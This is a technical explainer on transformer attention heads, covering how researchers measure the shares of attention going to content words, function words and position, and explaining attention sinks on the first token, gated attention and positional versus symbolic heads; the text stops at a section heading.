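# How much of a transformer's attention serves content, and how much serves position, grammar and idling

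## How an attention head works, and three ways to count its share of content

A transformer is a neural network that processes text by passing information between words, layer after layer. Almost every large language model is one. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design as a translation model that relied entirely on a mechanism called attention, without the word-by-word recurrence of earlier systems. Attention runs in small parallel units called attention heads, and a large model has hundreds or thousands of them. At every word, each head spreads a fixed amount of attention over the text so far. Some of it goes to words that carry the subject matter, and some goes to neighbouring words, to articles and punctuation, or to the first token of the text, regardless of what that token is. Researchers' estimates of these shares differ a good deal,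 partly because they define "content" differently and partly because they measure shares of different things.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, *Transformers* (2024), a set of MIT lecture notes, splits "talked" into "talk" and "ed". Punctuation marks and line breaks are tokens too, and many models put a special marker at the start of the text.

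The model first looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running total at each position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, about a dozen in a small model and 96 or more in a large one. Each layer has a set of attention heads followed by a feedforward network. Both read the current vector at a position, compute something from it and add the result back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself, so what one component writes stays there unless a later one cancels it. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and those scores into probabilities for the next token.

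Attention is the only component of a transformer that takes input from other positions (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, *Speech and Language Processing*). The feedforward network processes each position separately. So if the word "storm" affects a prediction twenty tokens later, a head or chain of heads carried that information there. In models that generate text from left to right, a mask restricts each position to attending to itself and earlier positions. In models such as BERT, each position can also attend to later ones.

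After a few layers, the stream at the position of "ferry" holds much besides "ferry", because heads have added material from earlier tokens. This complicates all the counting, because when researchers report that a head attends to a token, they mean that it reads everything the stream holds at that token's position.

### One head on a five-token sentence

Each head has four matrices of learned numbers. Three of them turn the vector $x$ at a position into a query, a key and a value:

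$$q_i = x_i W^Q, \qquad k_j = x_j W^K, \qquad v_j = x_j W^V$$

The query belongs to the position $i$ that is doing the reading. The keys and values belong to the positions $j$ that it can read from. The head multiplies the query with each key to get a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into attention weights:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}$$

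Here $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key. Finally the head adds up the values in proportion to the weights, and the fourth matrix, the output projection $W^O$, brings the sum to the width of the residual stream:

$$a_i = \Big(\sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j\Big) W^O$$

This example follows a head at the last position of the sentence "the storm sank the ferry", with one token per word. Keys have four entries, so the divisor is 2, and the query at "ferry" is (2, 2, 0, 0). The keys and values in the table are invented.

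| Token | Key | Query · key | Score | $e^{\text{score}}$ | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.031 | (0, 1) |
| storm | (2, 0, 0, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.230 | (4, 0) |
| sank | (1, 2, 1, 0) | 6 | 3 | 20.09 | 0.624 | (1, 3) |
| the | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.031 | (0, 1) |
| ferry | (0, 1, 0, 2) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.084 | (2, 0) |

The exponentials add up to about 32.2, and dividing each one by that total gives the weights. "Sank" gets 62 percent of the attention and "storm" 23 percent. The two occurrences of "the" get equal weights because their keys differ only in the fourth number, which this query multiplies by zero. The weighted sum of the values is (1.71, 1.93). Suppose the residual stream is six numbers wide and $W^O$ turns a pair $(a, b)$ into $(a, 0, b, 0, 0, b-a)$. Then the head adds (1.71, 0, 1.93, 0, 0, 0.22) to the stream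 at "ferry" and leaves the other three numbers unchanged. Real heads also write to a small part of a wide stream. In the original transformer, the stream had 512 numbers, and each key and value in a head had 64.

The division by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the weights from becoming too lopsided. *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026) proves that if the entries of queries and keys are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$. Without the division, keys with more entries would therefore produce larger scores just because they have more entries. In the example, "sank" would get 86 percent of the attention instead of 62.

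Textbooks usually describe a layer as joining the results of all its heads into one long vector and multiplying that by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this is equivalent to each head adding its own output to the stream separately, so a researcher can isolate or delete one head's contribution. The attention formula itself takes no account of word order. Without a mask, shuffling the input only shuffles the outputs in the same way. Models therefore have to add position information from outside the formula, and most current ones do so with rotary position encoding (RoPE), which rotates queries and keys by angles that grow with position.

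### The weights have to sum to 1

Softmax divides by the total, so the weights at a reading position always sum to 1. The head must therefore distribute all of this weight even if no position is useful. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) calls this a "mandatory budget".

A head can't avoid attending by giving every token a low score. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so subtracting 100 from every score in the table leaves the weights unchanged. If the query at "ferry" matched nothing and every score were 0, each token would get a weight of 0.2. The weighted sum would be (1.4, 1.0), the average of five unrelated values, and the head would still add it to the stream.

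No choice of weights makes this head write nothing. For every value $(a, b)$ in the table, $a/2 + b$ is at least 1, so the same is true of any weighted average of those values, and the head cannot output (0, 0). If training has given some token a value close to zero, a head can write almost nothing by putting its weight on that token. Researchers call a token that draws attention in this way, usually the first one, an attention sink.

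In some newer designs, a head's weights on the tokens don't have to sum to 1. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models give each head an extra learned score that belongs to no token, which *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) describes as a "skip" option. The softmax includes this score, but the model then discards its share of the weight without rescaling the rest, as *Heads of Security* (2026) explains. With an extra score of 3 in the example, the weights on the five real tokens would sum to 0.62. For the query that matches nothing, they would sum to 0.20, so the head's output would be a fifth of what it would be without the extra score. Anyone who reports shares of attention for such a model has to say whether the total includes the discarded part.

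### Where to read and what to copy

The formula contains two separate computations, and much of the confusion about attention comes from running them together. Written out in full, the score and the output are

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i\, W^Q (W^K)^{\top} x_j^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad a_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, x_j\, W^V W^O$$

The query and key matrices determine where the head reads, and the value and output matrices determine what it copies from there and in what form. Elhage and colleagues call these the QK circuit and the OV circuit. Changing $W^V$ in the example leaves every attention weight the same but changes what the head writes. If $W^V$ were all zeros, the head would write nothing. With other choices of $W^V$, the head might use its weight of 0.624 on "sank" to copy the identity of the verb, or only the fact that it is in the past tense.

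The separation also limits what a head can express. Elhage and colleagues describe a head that raises the probability of "mind" when a later "in" attends to "keep", and of "bay" when a later "at" does. The head copies the same information from "keep" whichever word attends to it, so it must also make "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" more likely. They found many such bugs in small models with a single layer of attention.

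### What "serves the content" can mean

The simplest way to decide whether attention serves content is to look at the word class of the attended token. Content tokens, which are nouns, adjectives and most verbs, carry subject matter. Function tokens include articles, prepositions, pronouns, conjunctions and punctuation marks. In the example, "storm", "sank" and "ferry" together receive 94 percent of the weight, and the two articles receive 6 percent.

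This is easy to compute, which explains its popularity, but studies draw the line between function words and content words differently. *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning* (2026) treats function words as a closed class, a small set of very frequent words, and counts numerals as content. *Geometric Properties of the Voronoi Tessellation in Latent Semantic Manifolds* (2026) uses a fixed list of 101 function words and a separate class for punctuation and blank space. It counts only purely alphabetic tokens as content words, which excludes dates written in digits. The paper calls this sorting coarse. *The Changing Geometry of Grammar* (2026) counts only determiners, pronouns and prepositions as function words, which leaves the "is" of "is sinking" in neither group. Word pieces are hard to classify with any list. The "ed" of "talked" marks only tense, but a rule that looks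 for known function words will count it as content unless it has a special class for fragments.

Function words make up roughly half of running English text, so a head that spread its attention evenly would give them about half of it without favoring grammar. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026), an interpretability study, corrects for this by comparing a group's share of the attention with its share of the tokens. The articles in the example are 40 percent of the tokens but get 6 percent of the attention, so this head attends to them far less than an even spread would.

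Even a perfect word list would label only the token and miss the information that has collected at its position. *The Changing Geometry of Grammar* describes how a function word's vector can absorb the meaning of the words around it. In a left-to-right model, the vector can absorb meaning only from earlier words. In "sank near the harbour", the vector at "near" can take in "sank" but not "harbour", so a head that attends to "near" may be retrieving information about the sinking.

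A different approach is to test why a token got the weight rather than another. Suppose someone inserts "without any warning" between "storm" and "sank". If the weight follows "storm" to its new position, the head selected the word for what it is, and it is called a symbolic head. If the weight stays at the same distance from the token doing the attending and falls on whatever token is now there, the head selected a position, and it is called a positional head. A head can also mix the two, because both kinds of information enter through the same product of query and key.

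Most people who ask how much attention serves content probably want to know whether what the head read affected the model's answer. To find out, researchers need an ablation, in which they remove or neutralise part of the model and see what changes. Neither the word list nor the moving test can show whether the answer was affected.

The three counts can differ widely for a head that always reads the previous token. In "the storm sank the ferry", it reads "the" at "storm", "storm" at "sank", "sank" at the second "the", and "the" at "ferry". Its selection is purely positional, since the words don't affect where it reads. Counted by word class, its attention is half content and half function, which reflects only how English alternates articles and nouns. If the text continues "Investigators asked what sank the ferry. It was the", the model can use information about "storm" that the previous-token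 head copied into the earlier position of "sank". A later head finds that position by its verb and copies the information, and the model answers "storm". Deleting the previous-token head removes this route to the answer, so a head that selects by position alone may still carry the content needed for the answer. Elhage and colleagues found a similar arrangement in two-layer models, where later heads depended on a previous-token head to find the right place, and they warn that looking at attention patterns alone would give the wrong idea of that head's role.

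Conversely, a head can give "storm" nearly all its attention weight because of the word's content, yet make no difference to the answer, because another head has already copied the same word.

### Shares of heads, of attention mass and of effect

Whichever meaning one picks, the percentage also depends on its denominator. Suppose a model with ten heads has to produce one answer. The first token is a start marker, which for simplicity counts as neither a content word nor a function word. One head puts 0.8 of its weight on the content word that the answer needs and 0.2 on the first token. Each of the other nine puts 0.9 on the first token, 0.05 on assorted content words and 0.05 on function words.

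Content's share is 10 percent when we count heads, because one head out of ten puts most of its weight on content. This kind of count needs a threshold, and the share depends on which threshold we choose. It also assumes that each head has one job, but the same head may fetch a word at one position and fall back on the first token at the next.

Attention mass avoids the threshold by adding up the weights themselves. For a set of tokens $S$, the share is

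$$\text{mass share}(S) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{\text{readings}} \; \sum_{j \in S} \alpha_{ij}$$

where a reading is one head at one position and $N$ is the number of readings. Since the weights of each reading sum to 1, $N$ is also the total mass. In the imaginary model the content words hold 0.8 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.25 out of 10, or 12.5 percent. But many researchers regard attention on the first token as idling and leave it out. That removes 8.3 of the 10 units, and the share of content jumps to 1.25 out of 1.7, which is 74 percent, with no change in the model.

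Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, takes the second approach. He sorts attention mass into categories by the attended token's position relative to the attending token, and excludes sinks from every share. His content category covers only content words at least 65 tokens back, so its share is not the share of all content words. A noun directly before the attending token, for example, counts as "previous token". Other counts adjust the weights before adding them up. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026), for instance, multiplies each weight by the length of the vector that the head writes from that position.

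To calculate the share of effect, suppose the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9. Removing the fetching head lowers this to 0.3, while removing the other nine lowers it only to 0.8. The fetching head accounts for 0.6 of the combined loss of 0.7, or 86 percent. By comparison, that head is 10 percent of the heads, and its attention to its target is 8 percent of the total mass.

Attention mass is faster to measure than the effect of ablation, and some memory-saving methods use it as a stand-in for effect by keeping only the tokens that have accumulated the most attention. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) points out that these methods implicitly assume that attention mass tracks causal importance, which needs to be tested. *Deneb-Vritra* therefore measures a head's mass separately from the damage caused by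 removing the head.

Measuring share by effect has its own difficulty, because effects have no fixed total. Attention weights sum to 1 by construction, but the losses from removing heads separately need not add up to the loss from removing them together. If removing all ten heads at once lowered the probability from 0.9 to 0.05, the full loss would be 0.85, more than the 0.7 from the two separate experiments, and the fetching head's share would drop from 86 percent to 71 percent. If a second head could fetch the same word, removing either one alone might have no effect, even though the model might lose the answer with both removed.

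## Attention that lands on the first token

In most large language models, the first token of a text receives far more attention than any other. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that a model with 15 billion parameters put 46.7 percent of its attention on the first token, and 83 percent in one layer. If attention were spread evenly over a text of 64 tokens, the first token would receive about 7 percent, and less in a longer text.

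The first token is often just the start marker, which holds nothing about the subject. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, counts a token as a sink only if it draws heavy attention without being informative.

Researchers noticed the pattern years before it had its present name. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) traces it to 2019, when Jesse Vig and Yonatan Belinkov described "null attention" in a language model and other groups described a similar "no-op" in BERT, where separator tokens play much the same role as the first token. Xiao, Tian and colleagues introduced the term "attention sink" in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023). They wanted to run models on endless text, such as a chat that lasts all day, and tried to save memory by keeping only the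 keys and values of the latest 1,024 tokens. Once the text outgrew that window, the perplexity of Llama-2-13B, a measure of its prediction error, rose to 5,158, which is as bad as guessing among 5,158 equally likely tokens. Keeping the first four tokens along with the latest 1,020 brought it down to 5.40. The words in those first four tokens hardly mattered, since replacing them with four line breaks gave a perplexity of 5.60.

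The softmax formula explains the collapse. Suppose the first token holds 0.8 of a head's weight and then drops out of memory. The remaining weights, which summed to 0.2, must now sum to 1, so each becomes five times as large. Tokens that the head had barely attended to then contribute about five times as much to its output.

### Two meanings of "80 percent"

The usual measure of sinks comes from Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*. For each head $h$ in layer $\ell$, they average the weight on the first token over all $T$ reading positions. The sink rate is the share of heads for which this average exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$:

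$$\bar\alpha^{(\ell,h)} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\alpha^{(\ell,h)}_{i1}, \qquad \text{sink rate} = \frac{1}{LH}\sum_{\ell,h}\mathbf{1}\big(\bar\alpha^{(\ell,h)} > \epsilon\big)$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers and $H$ the number of heads per layer. Barbero and colleagues computed the sink rate for three sizes of Llama 3.1 over 170 prompts, with a strict threshold of 0.8. The last column of the table, calculated from their figures, gives the range of attention mass that each sink rate allows.

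| Model | Layers | Heads | Sink rate at 0.8 | Possible mass on the first token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 1,024 | 45.97% | 37–89% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 5,120 | 73.49% | 59–95% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 16,128 | 78.29% | 63–96% |

The ranges are wide because the sink rate shows only whether each head is above the threshold. In the 405B model, the heads above the threshold could all average 0.81 while the others average 0, or they could all average 1 while the others average just below 0.8.

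Barbero and colleagues claim that about 80 percent of this model's heads form strong sinks (78.29 percent in the table). They separately claim that almost 80 percent of the attention in a typical prompt goes to the start marker. For details of the second claim, the paper refers to the same section, which reports only sink rates. The share of heads that form sinks doesn't establish how much attention the start marker receives, though the second claim may well be right, since 80 percent is well within the possible range.

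The threshold matters just as much. In *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the same 8B model with a threshold of 0.3 and got 93.69 percent, about twice the figure at 0.8. Some of the difference may come from the texts, because Peng and colleagues used at most 64 tokens and Gu and colleagues found that the rate tends to drop as texts get longer. But if the texts were comparable, nearly half the heads in the model would give the first token an average weight between 0.3 and 0.8. The lower threshold counts these heads as sinks even though they give a good part of their weight to other tokens. Gu and colleagues, who chose 0.3, concede that there is no principled way to find the best value. The survey by Su and colleagues quotes a count that needs no threshold, which found that the first token gets the largest weight in 98 percent of heads in Llama and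 other common models. But a head can qualify under that count by giving the first token a weight of only 0.1, as long as every other token gets less.

### How the first token becomes a sink

In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced the process through several Llama and Qwen models. It starts at the first position, where the token can attend only to itself, so every head gives it weight 1 whatever the query and key. The heads' output there is therefore the same linear function of the token's vector in every text. In the early layers, this function pushes the vector toward one direction, $s$.

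An early feedforward network responds strongly to that direction. In Llama 2 7B it is the one in the second layer. For a few of its output numbers, the network behaves approximately like

$$\text{output}_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s \cdot \tilde{x})^2$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is the incoming vector after rescaling and $\lambda_k$ is very large. Doubling the component along $s$ quadruples the output. The vectors of most tokens barely point along $s$, so little happens to them. At the first position, the output reaches extreme values, which researchers call massive activations. They appear in a handful of entries of the vector, always in nearly the same proportions. Sun and colleagues tried whole vocabularies on seven models and found that more than 98 percent of tokens produce massive activations when they come first, and that the same tokens rarely do so elsewhere. Full stops and line breaks can also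 produce them, because some early heads at those tokens attend almost entirely to the token itself, which imitates the isolation of the first position.

The extreme values then stay in the residual stream because later layers typically add values to these entries that are a hundred to a thousand times smaller. Near the end of the model, one or a few blocks cancel the extreme values by adding values of the same size and opposite sign.

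The model rescales every vector before it reaches the heads, so large numbers don't attract attention by themselves. This step, called normalisation, divides the vector by its length and multiplies it by the square root of its number of entries. For example, the vectors of two different first tokens might become (800, −400, 3, 1) and (800, −400, −2, 5). Normalisation turns them into about (1.79, −0.89, 0.01, 0.00) and (1.79, −0.89, 0.00, 0.01). The two large entries are now an ordinary size, and the entries that differ between the tokens are close to zero. Heads in the middle layers therefore receive nearly the same vector from the first position in every text, and compute nearly the same key from it.

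Because the first token's key is fixed, heads can easily learn to attend to it. In heads that form sinks, the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to this key than to the keys of other tokens, so the first token gets a high score whatever the text is about. Gu and colleagues found that in Llama 3 8B the first token's key is shorter than the others. Its score is still high because the angle between it and the queries is small.

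The first token can take most of the weight with a moderate advantage in score. If 999 other tokens all score 0, it needs a score of about 8.3 to take 80 percent. If one of the other tokens then scores 2 points higher than the first, that token takes 86 percent of the weight and the first token's share falls to 12 percent. A head can therefore put most of its weight on the first token by default and still shift it to another token that matches strongly.

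Peng and colleagues offer a more detailed account of how a model identifies the first position without any help from a start marker. Every other position averages the values of several tokens, and values that point in different directions partly cancel. In their simplified model, each value vector has length 1 and a cosine of $c$ with a shared axis, and the expected squared length of a head's weighted sum is

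$$c^2 + (1-c^2)\sum_j \alpha_{ij}^2$$

At the first position the only weight is 1, so the squared length is 1. With $c = 0.5$ and ten equally weighted tokens, the squared length is 0.325 and the length is 0.57. Real models show the same decline. In the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the average length of the attention output falls from 0.87 at the first position to 0.59 at token index 64. The feedforward networks of the first two layers amplify this difference, and after two layers the vector at the first position points in the same direction in every text.

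This circuit doesn't need meaningful content. When Peng and colleagues removed the start marker from Llama 3.1 8B, leaving an ordinary word first, the sink rate across the whole model fell only from 93.69 to 89.40 percent. From the third layer onward, it was about 95.4 percent with or without the marker. Gu and colleagues fed Llama 3 8B random tokens and measured a sink rate of 91 percent. In Mistral-7B, however, removing the start marker cuts the sink rate from 87.45 to 1.87 percent. Peng and colleagues attribute this to Mistral's sliding window, which limits each position to recent tokens. In their account, the first position was often out of reach, so the model came to rely on the marker itself.

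Sinks form differently in other models. In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) studied the smallest GPT-2, which adds a learned vector for each position to the token's vector and a learned constant, or bias, to each query. In layers 4 to 11, tokens in the second half of each text put an average attention weight of 0.563 on the first position. Replacing the first position's vector with the second position's cut this to 0.017, and setting the query biases to zero cut it to 0.251. Erasing the first token's identity left it at 0.561. Llama also has sinks but lacks most of these parts, so Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that no single mechanism produces all sinks.

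Attention sinks do not require massive activations. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch and added a second normalisation after each block. The largest activation fell from 3,818 to 520, but the sink rate fell only from 46.0 to 44.7 percent. When they replaced normalisation with another operation, the largest activation fell to 153 and the sink rate rose to 61.0 percent. Sinks probably help prediction in some way, because training produces them by such different means.

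### Why training produces sinks

The simplest explanation is that a sink lets a head do almost nothing. Barbero and colleagues examined a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and to the start marker otherwise. In the text they examined, the start marker has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe has the longest, so the head makes a large change after an apostrophe and a very small one everywhere else.

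That evidence comes from one head, but Gu and colleagues tested the idea more directly in small models of about 60 million parameters. They gave each head an extra learned key that belonged to no token and fixed its value vector at zero, so any weight on it added nothing to the output. The sink moved entirely to the extra key, which had a sink rate of 73 percent, while the first token's rate was 0. Prediction error stayed the same. They then fixed the extra value vector at something other than zero. The longer they made this vector, the more the sink moved back to the first token, whose value training could still make harmless. This result is hard to explain unless the sink's purpose is to receive weight without changing the output.

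They also removed the rule that weights must sum to 1. With a sigmoid function, which sets each weight separately, the sink rate was 0.4 percent. When they divided the sigmoid weights by their total, so that the weights summed to 1 again, the rate was 30 percent. At one billion parameters, dropping the rule reduced the rate from 45 to about 2 percent, but the prediction error was slightly higher (a loss of 3.10 against 3.07).

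The sum-to-1 rule isn't the whole cause of sinks. They are absent at the start of training and appear only once a model has learned to predict reasonably well. In *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, changing only the training objective removed almost all of the sink, but the models tested had about a million parameters, so this is weak evidence about large ones. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) also reports concentration on the first token in Mamba, which carries a running state from token to token and has no softmax attention. The paper treats each of Mamba's 4,096 channels per layer as the counterpart of a head, samples 200 of them, and finds that the first token's share grows with depth until it dominates. How closely this resembles a transformer's sink depends on how good the analogy between channels and heads is.

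Barbero and colleagues argue that a network benefits from having so many heads that do little because this limits over-mixing. Over dozens of layers, the heads' repeated averaging can make the vectors at different positions so similar that the model can no longer distinguish them. They derive an upper limit on how much a small change at position $i$ can alter the final vector at position $j$. To compute it, they multiply the attention weights along each path from $i$ to $j$ through the layers, with an allowance for the residual stream, and add up the results. Attention to the first token reduces the weight on most of these paths, which slows the mixing.

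On this account, larger models and models trained on longer texts should have stronger sinks. The three Llama models fit the first prediction. Barbero and colleagues tested the second by training models of about 120 million parameters on 5 billion tokens each, varying only the length of the training texts. The models trained on 128 tokens at a time had essentially no sinks, while those trained on longer texts had many more, though their prediction error was similar.

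They also changed a single word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, for example "greatest" to "best", and followed the effect through the layers. Without the start marker, the change spread much further. But removing the marker can damage a model in other ways, so this evidence is weaker than it looks. In one of their own experiments, a small model had trained with the marker always in first place. Removing it cut the sink rate from 90.84 to 0.05 percent and raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56, which means perplexity rose from about 15 to about 1,900. That model had lost far more than a limit on mixing between tokens. A model trained without a fixed marker put its sink on whatever token came first, and adding a marker changed almost nothing, with losses of 2.69 and 2.70. The damage to the first model therefore shows how much it had come to depend on one particular token. In Mistral-7B, by contrast, removing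 the marker eliminates nearly all of the sinks and slightly lowers the loss, from 2.44 to 2.39, on the short texts that Peng and colleagues used.

A third explanation, from Sun and colleagues, is that sinks help heads concentrate on nearby text. They observed that heads with sinks give most of their remaining attention to tokens close to the current position. A head that puts 0.7 of its attention on the first token and 0.25 on nearby tokens has almost nothing left for the thousands of tokens in between. To test the explanation, they varied which positions counted toward the training loss. When early positions counted, the sink rate was similar for a maximum context of 256 tokens (42.1 percent) and one of 4,096 (46.0 percent). When only positions from 1,024 to 4,096 counted, the rate fell to 13.0 percent with the same perplexity. When only positions from 2,048 to 4,096 counted, it was 1.2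 percent.

These results seem to conflict with the over-mixing account. On that account, positions with thousands of tokens before them should need sinks most, yet models trained only on such positions had the fewest. The finding that sinks stayed about as common whatever the maximum length also seems to contradict the experiment by Barbero and colleagues, but the two could be compatible. Barbero and colleagues found almost no sinks at 128 tokens, which is below the shortest maximum that Sun and colleagues tried, and the models in the two experiments differed greatly in size and training data.

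The experiment shows that prediction at early positions encourages sinks. The idea that this happens because sinks favour nearby text is a further inference, and the do-nothing account offers another possible reason. At position 3,000, a head with nothing useful to read can spread its weight over so many tokens that the differences between them largely cancel. At position 10 there are too few tokens for this, so the head would need a sink more. None of these papers tests that possibility separately.

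The last possible explanation is that the first token carries a summary of the text, which later positions read. A start marker can't do this in an ordinary left-to-right model, because its position can attend only to itself. Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *BOS Summary*, confirmed that the marker's vector is nearly identical across inputs in two models that handle both images and text. They cite other work suggesting that sinks can carry global information, which is possible for sinks at later positions or in models that attend in both directions.

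Zhu and colleagues then made the marker summarize the prompt. In a single layer, while the model processed the prompt, they let the marker's position attend to all of it and left the other positions unchanged. In Qwen3-VL, a model for images and text, the marker's vector became specific enough to identify the right input among 500 up to 97 percent of the time. In later layers, the marker's share of attention fell by 52 percentage points in Qwen3-VL and by 2 points in Llama 3.1 8B, and attention moved toward the prompt. Average test scores rose in both models, by 1.4 points over the next-best method in Qwen3-VL and by 3.6 points in Llama. The gain was larger in Llama, where attention had barely changed, so the size of the attention shift was a poor guide to the benefit.

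The near no-op explanation has the strongest evidence of the four, because Gu and colleagues could move the sink by changing only how harmless the alternative was. Over-mixing and short-range reading would each explain why a network benefits from heads that can do almost nothing, and both could be true.

### Models without sinks

If a sink is a way to switch a head off, then a model with a proper switch shouldn't need one. Qiu and colleagues built such a switch, which they call a gate. After a head has computed its weighted sum of values, the model multiplies the result by numbers between 0 and 1 that it calculates from the current vector at the reading position:

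$$a_i' = \Big(\sum_{j \le i}\alpha_{ij}v_j\Big) \odot \sigma(x_i W_\theta)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, $W_\theta$ is a learned matrix, and $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. In the 15-billion-parameter model, the gate reduced the first token's share of attention from 46.7 to 4.8 percent. In the layer where the share had been 83 percent, it fell to 4 percent. In a comparison of models trained on 400 billion tokens, the gate also improved performance, lowering perplexity from 6.03 to 5.76 and raising the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 58.8 to 60.8. Adding a similar or larger number of parameters elsewhere in the model helped less.

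The gate has to respond to the text and act on each head separately. When Sun and colleagues repeated the experiment, a gate that depends on the current vector lowered the sink rate from 46.0 to 4.5 percent, while a gate with fixed learned values lowered it only to 42.2 percent. A single gate shared by all heads lowered it to 31.2 percent. The drop from 46.0 to 4.5 percent resembles the figures of Qiu and colleagues only by coincidence, since one pair counts heads and the other measures mass. Gating did not have this effect in the million-parameter models of *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, so the effect may depend on scale.

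According to the same paper, Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters and a context of one million tokens, already uses gated attention in 24 of its 93 layers. The other 69 use a form of attention that keeps a fixed-size memory instead of all past keys and values. Kimi K3's developers have published benchmark scores but no measurements of sinks.

Learned sink terms, such as the extra score in OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, are the other main approach. They mostly move the idle attention rather than remove it, and they may not move all of it. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that a term like the one in GPT-OSS absorbed most of the idle attention in some heads, but the first token remained the main sink in others. The paper's final design leaves the term out.

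The 42 points of attention freed in a gated model do not necessarily go to content. The gate acts after the softmax, so a head's weights still sum to 1. When the head has nothing to contribute, those weights can fall on any tokens, because the gate can multiply the result by almost zero. The head in the earlier ferry example gave 94 percent of its weight to content words. With a gate of 0.02, its weights would be the same, but its output would be a fiftieth as large. A count of attention mass would still classify most of that head's attention as serving content, even though the head was effectively off.

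Peng and colleagues trained one-billion-parameter models on 20 billion tokens, some with gates and some with a method that forces a strong sink by reserving part of the residual stream for the first position. At one learning rate, the gated model had a sink rate of 0.5 percent and the forced-sink model had a rate of 71.3 percent. Their average benchmark scores were 54.55 and 54.60, both above the ordinary model's 52.26. Models can therefore perform about equally well with almost no sinks or with sinks in most heads.

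In an ordinary model, a large share of attention on the first token indicates that many heads contribute little at many positions. The model may still use a lot of content, because a single head can account for most of the effect, as in the earlier ten-head example. Comparing an ordinary model with a gated one requires the gate values as well as the attention weights, because their product determines how much a head passes on.

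## Attention guided by position and attention guided by the token

A head may attend to the first token because of the token's position, as most sinks in Llama 3.1 8B do, or because of which token it is, as in Mistral-7B. The same ambiguity applies to any other token a head attends to. If "ferry" attends to "sank" in "the storm sank the ferry", the head may be selecting the verb or whichever token is two places back. Moving the tokens, as in the earlier example with "without any warning", can distinguish between these explanations.

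### Scores that stay and scores that move

Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, turn this idea into two definitions. In simplified notation, let $s_i(x, p)$ be the score, before the softmax, that the reading position $i$ gives to a vector $x$ standing at an earlier position $p$, and let $x_j$ be the vector that stands at position $j$ in the original text. The notation separates what is at a position from the position itself. Let $\pi$ be any shuffle of the earlier positions. A head acts positionally on a text if

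$$s_i(x_{\pi(j)},\, j) = s_i(x_j,\, j) \qquad \text{for all } j < i \text{ and all shuffles } \pi$$

Each position then keeps its score whichever token lands there. The head acts symbolically if

$$s_i(x_j,\, \pi(j)) = s_i(x_j,\, j) \qquad \text{for all } j < i \text{ and all shuffles } \pi$$

Each token then keeps its score wherever it goes.

Both definitions describe how a head behaves at one position in one text. If the earlier part of the text repeats a single word and all its keys are the same, a head with rotary encoding acts positionally on it, even if the head acts differently on other texts. A head with no position encoding acts symbolically on every text. When the text repeats a single word, that head meets both definitions because all its scores are equal.

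Urrutia and colleagues prove that a head can come close to both definitions only in this uninteresting way. Suppose the head reads from position $n$, and $\lambda$ is the list of its scores for the $n-1$ earlier positions. Then

$$\operatorname{Var}(\lambda) \le \frac{\lVert \delta^{\text{pos}} \rVert^2 + \lVert \delta^{\text{sym}} \rVert^2}{(n-1)!\,(n-1)}$$

Here $\delta^{\text{pos}}$ lists how much the score at each position changes under each shuffle, and $\delta^{\text{sym}}$ lists how much each token's score changes when the token moves. The denominator is the length of each list. The right side is therefore the sum of the average squared departures from positional and from symbolic behaviour. If both are small, the scores hardly vary, and the softmax turns them into nearly uniform weights.

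A case with two earlier tokens shows why. Suppose "storm" scores 2 in the first place and "sank" scores 3 in the second. If they trade places, a positional head must give "sank" a score of 2, and a symbolic head must give it 3. A head that gives both tokens 2.5 after the swap is off by 0.5 from each requirement. Half of the shuffles leave the order unchanged, so the average squared departure is 0.125 from each behaviour, or 0.25 in total. This equals the variance of the scores 2 and 3, which is the smallest total the theorem allows. The general proof makes the same comparison for all pairs of tokens.

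### The swap test

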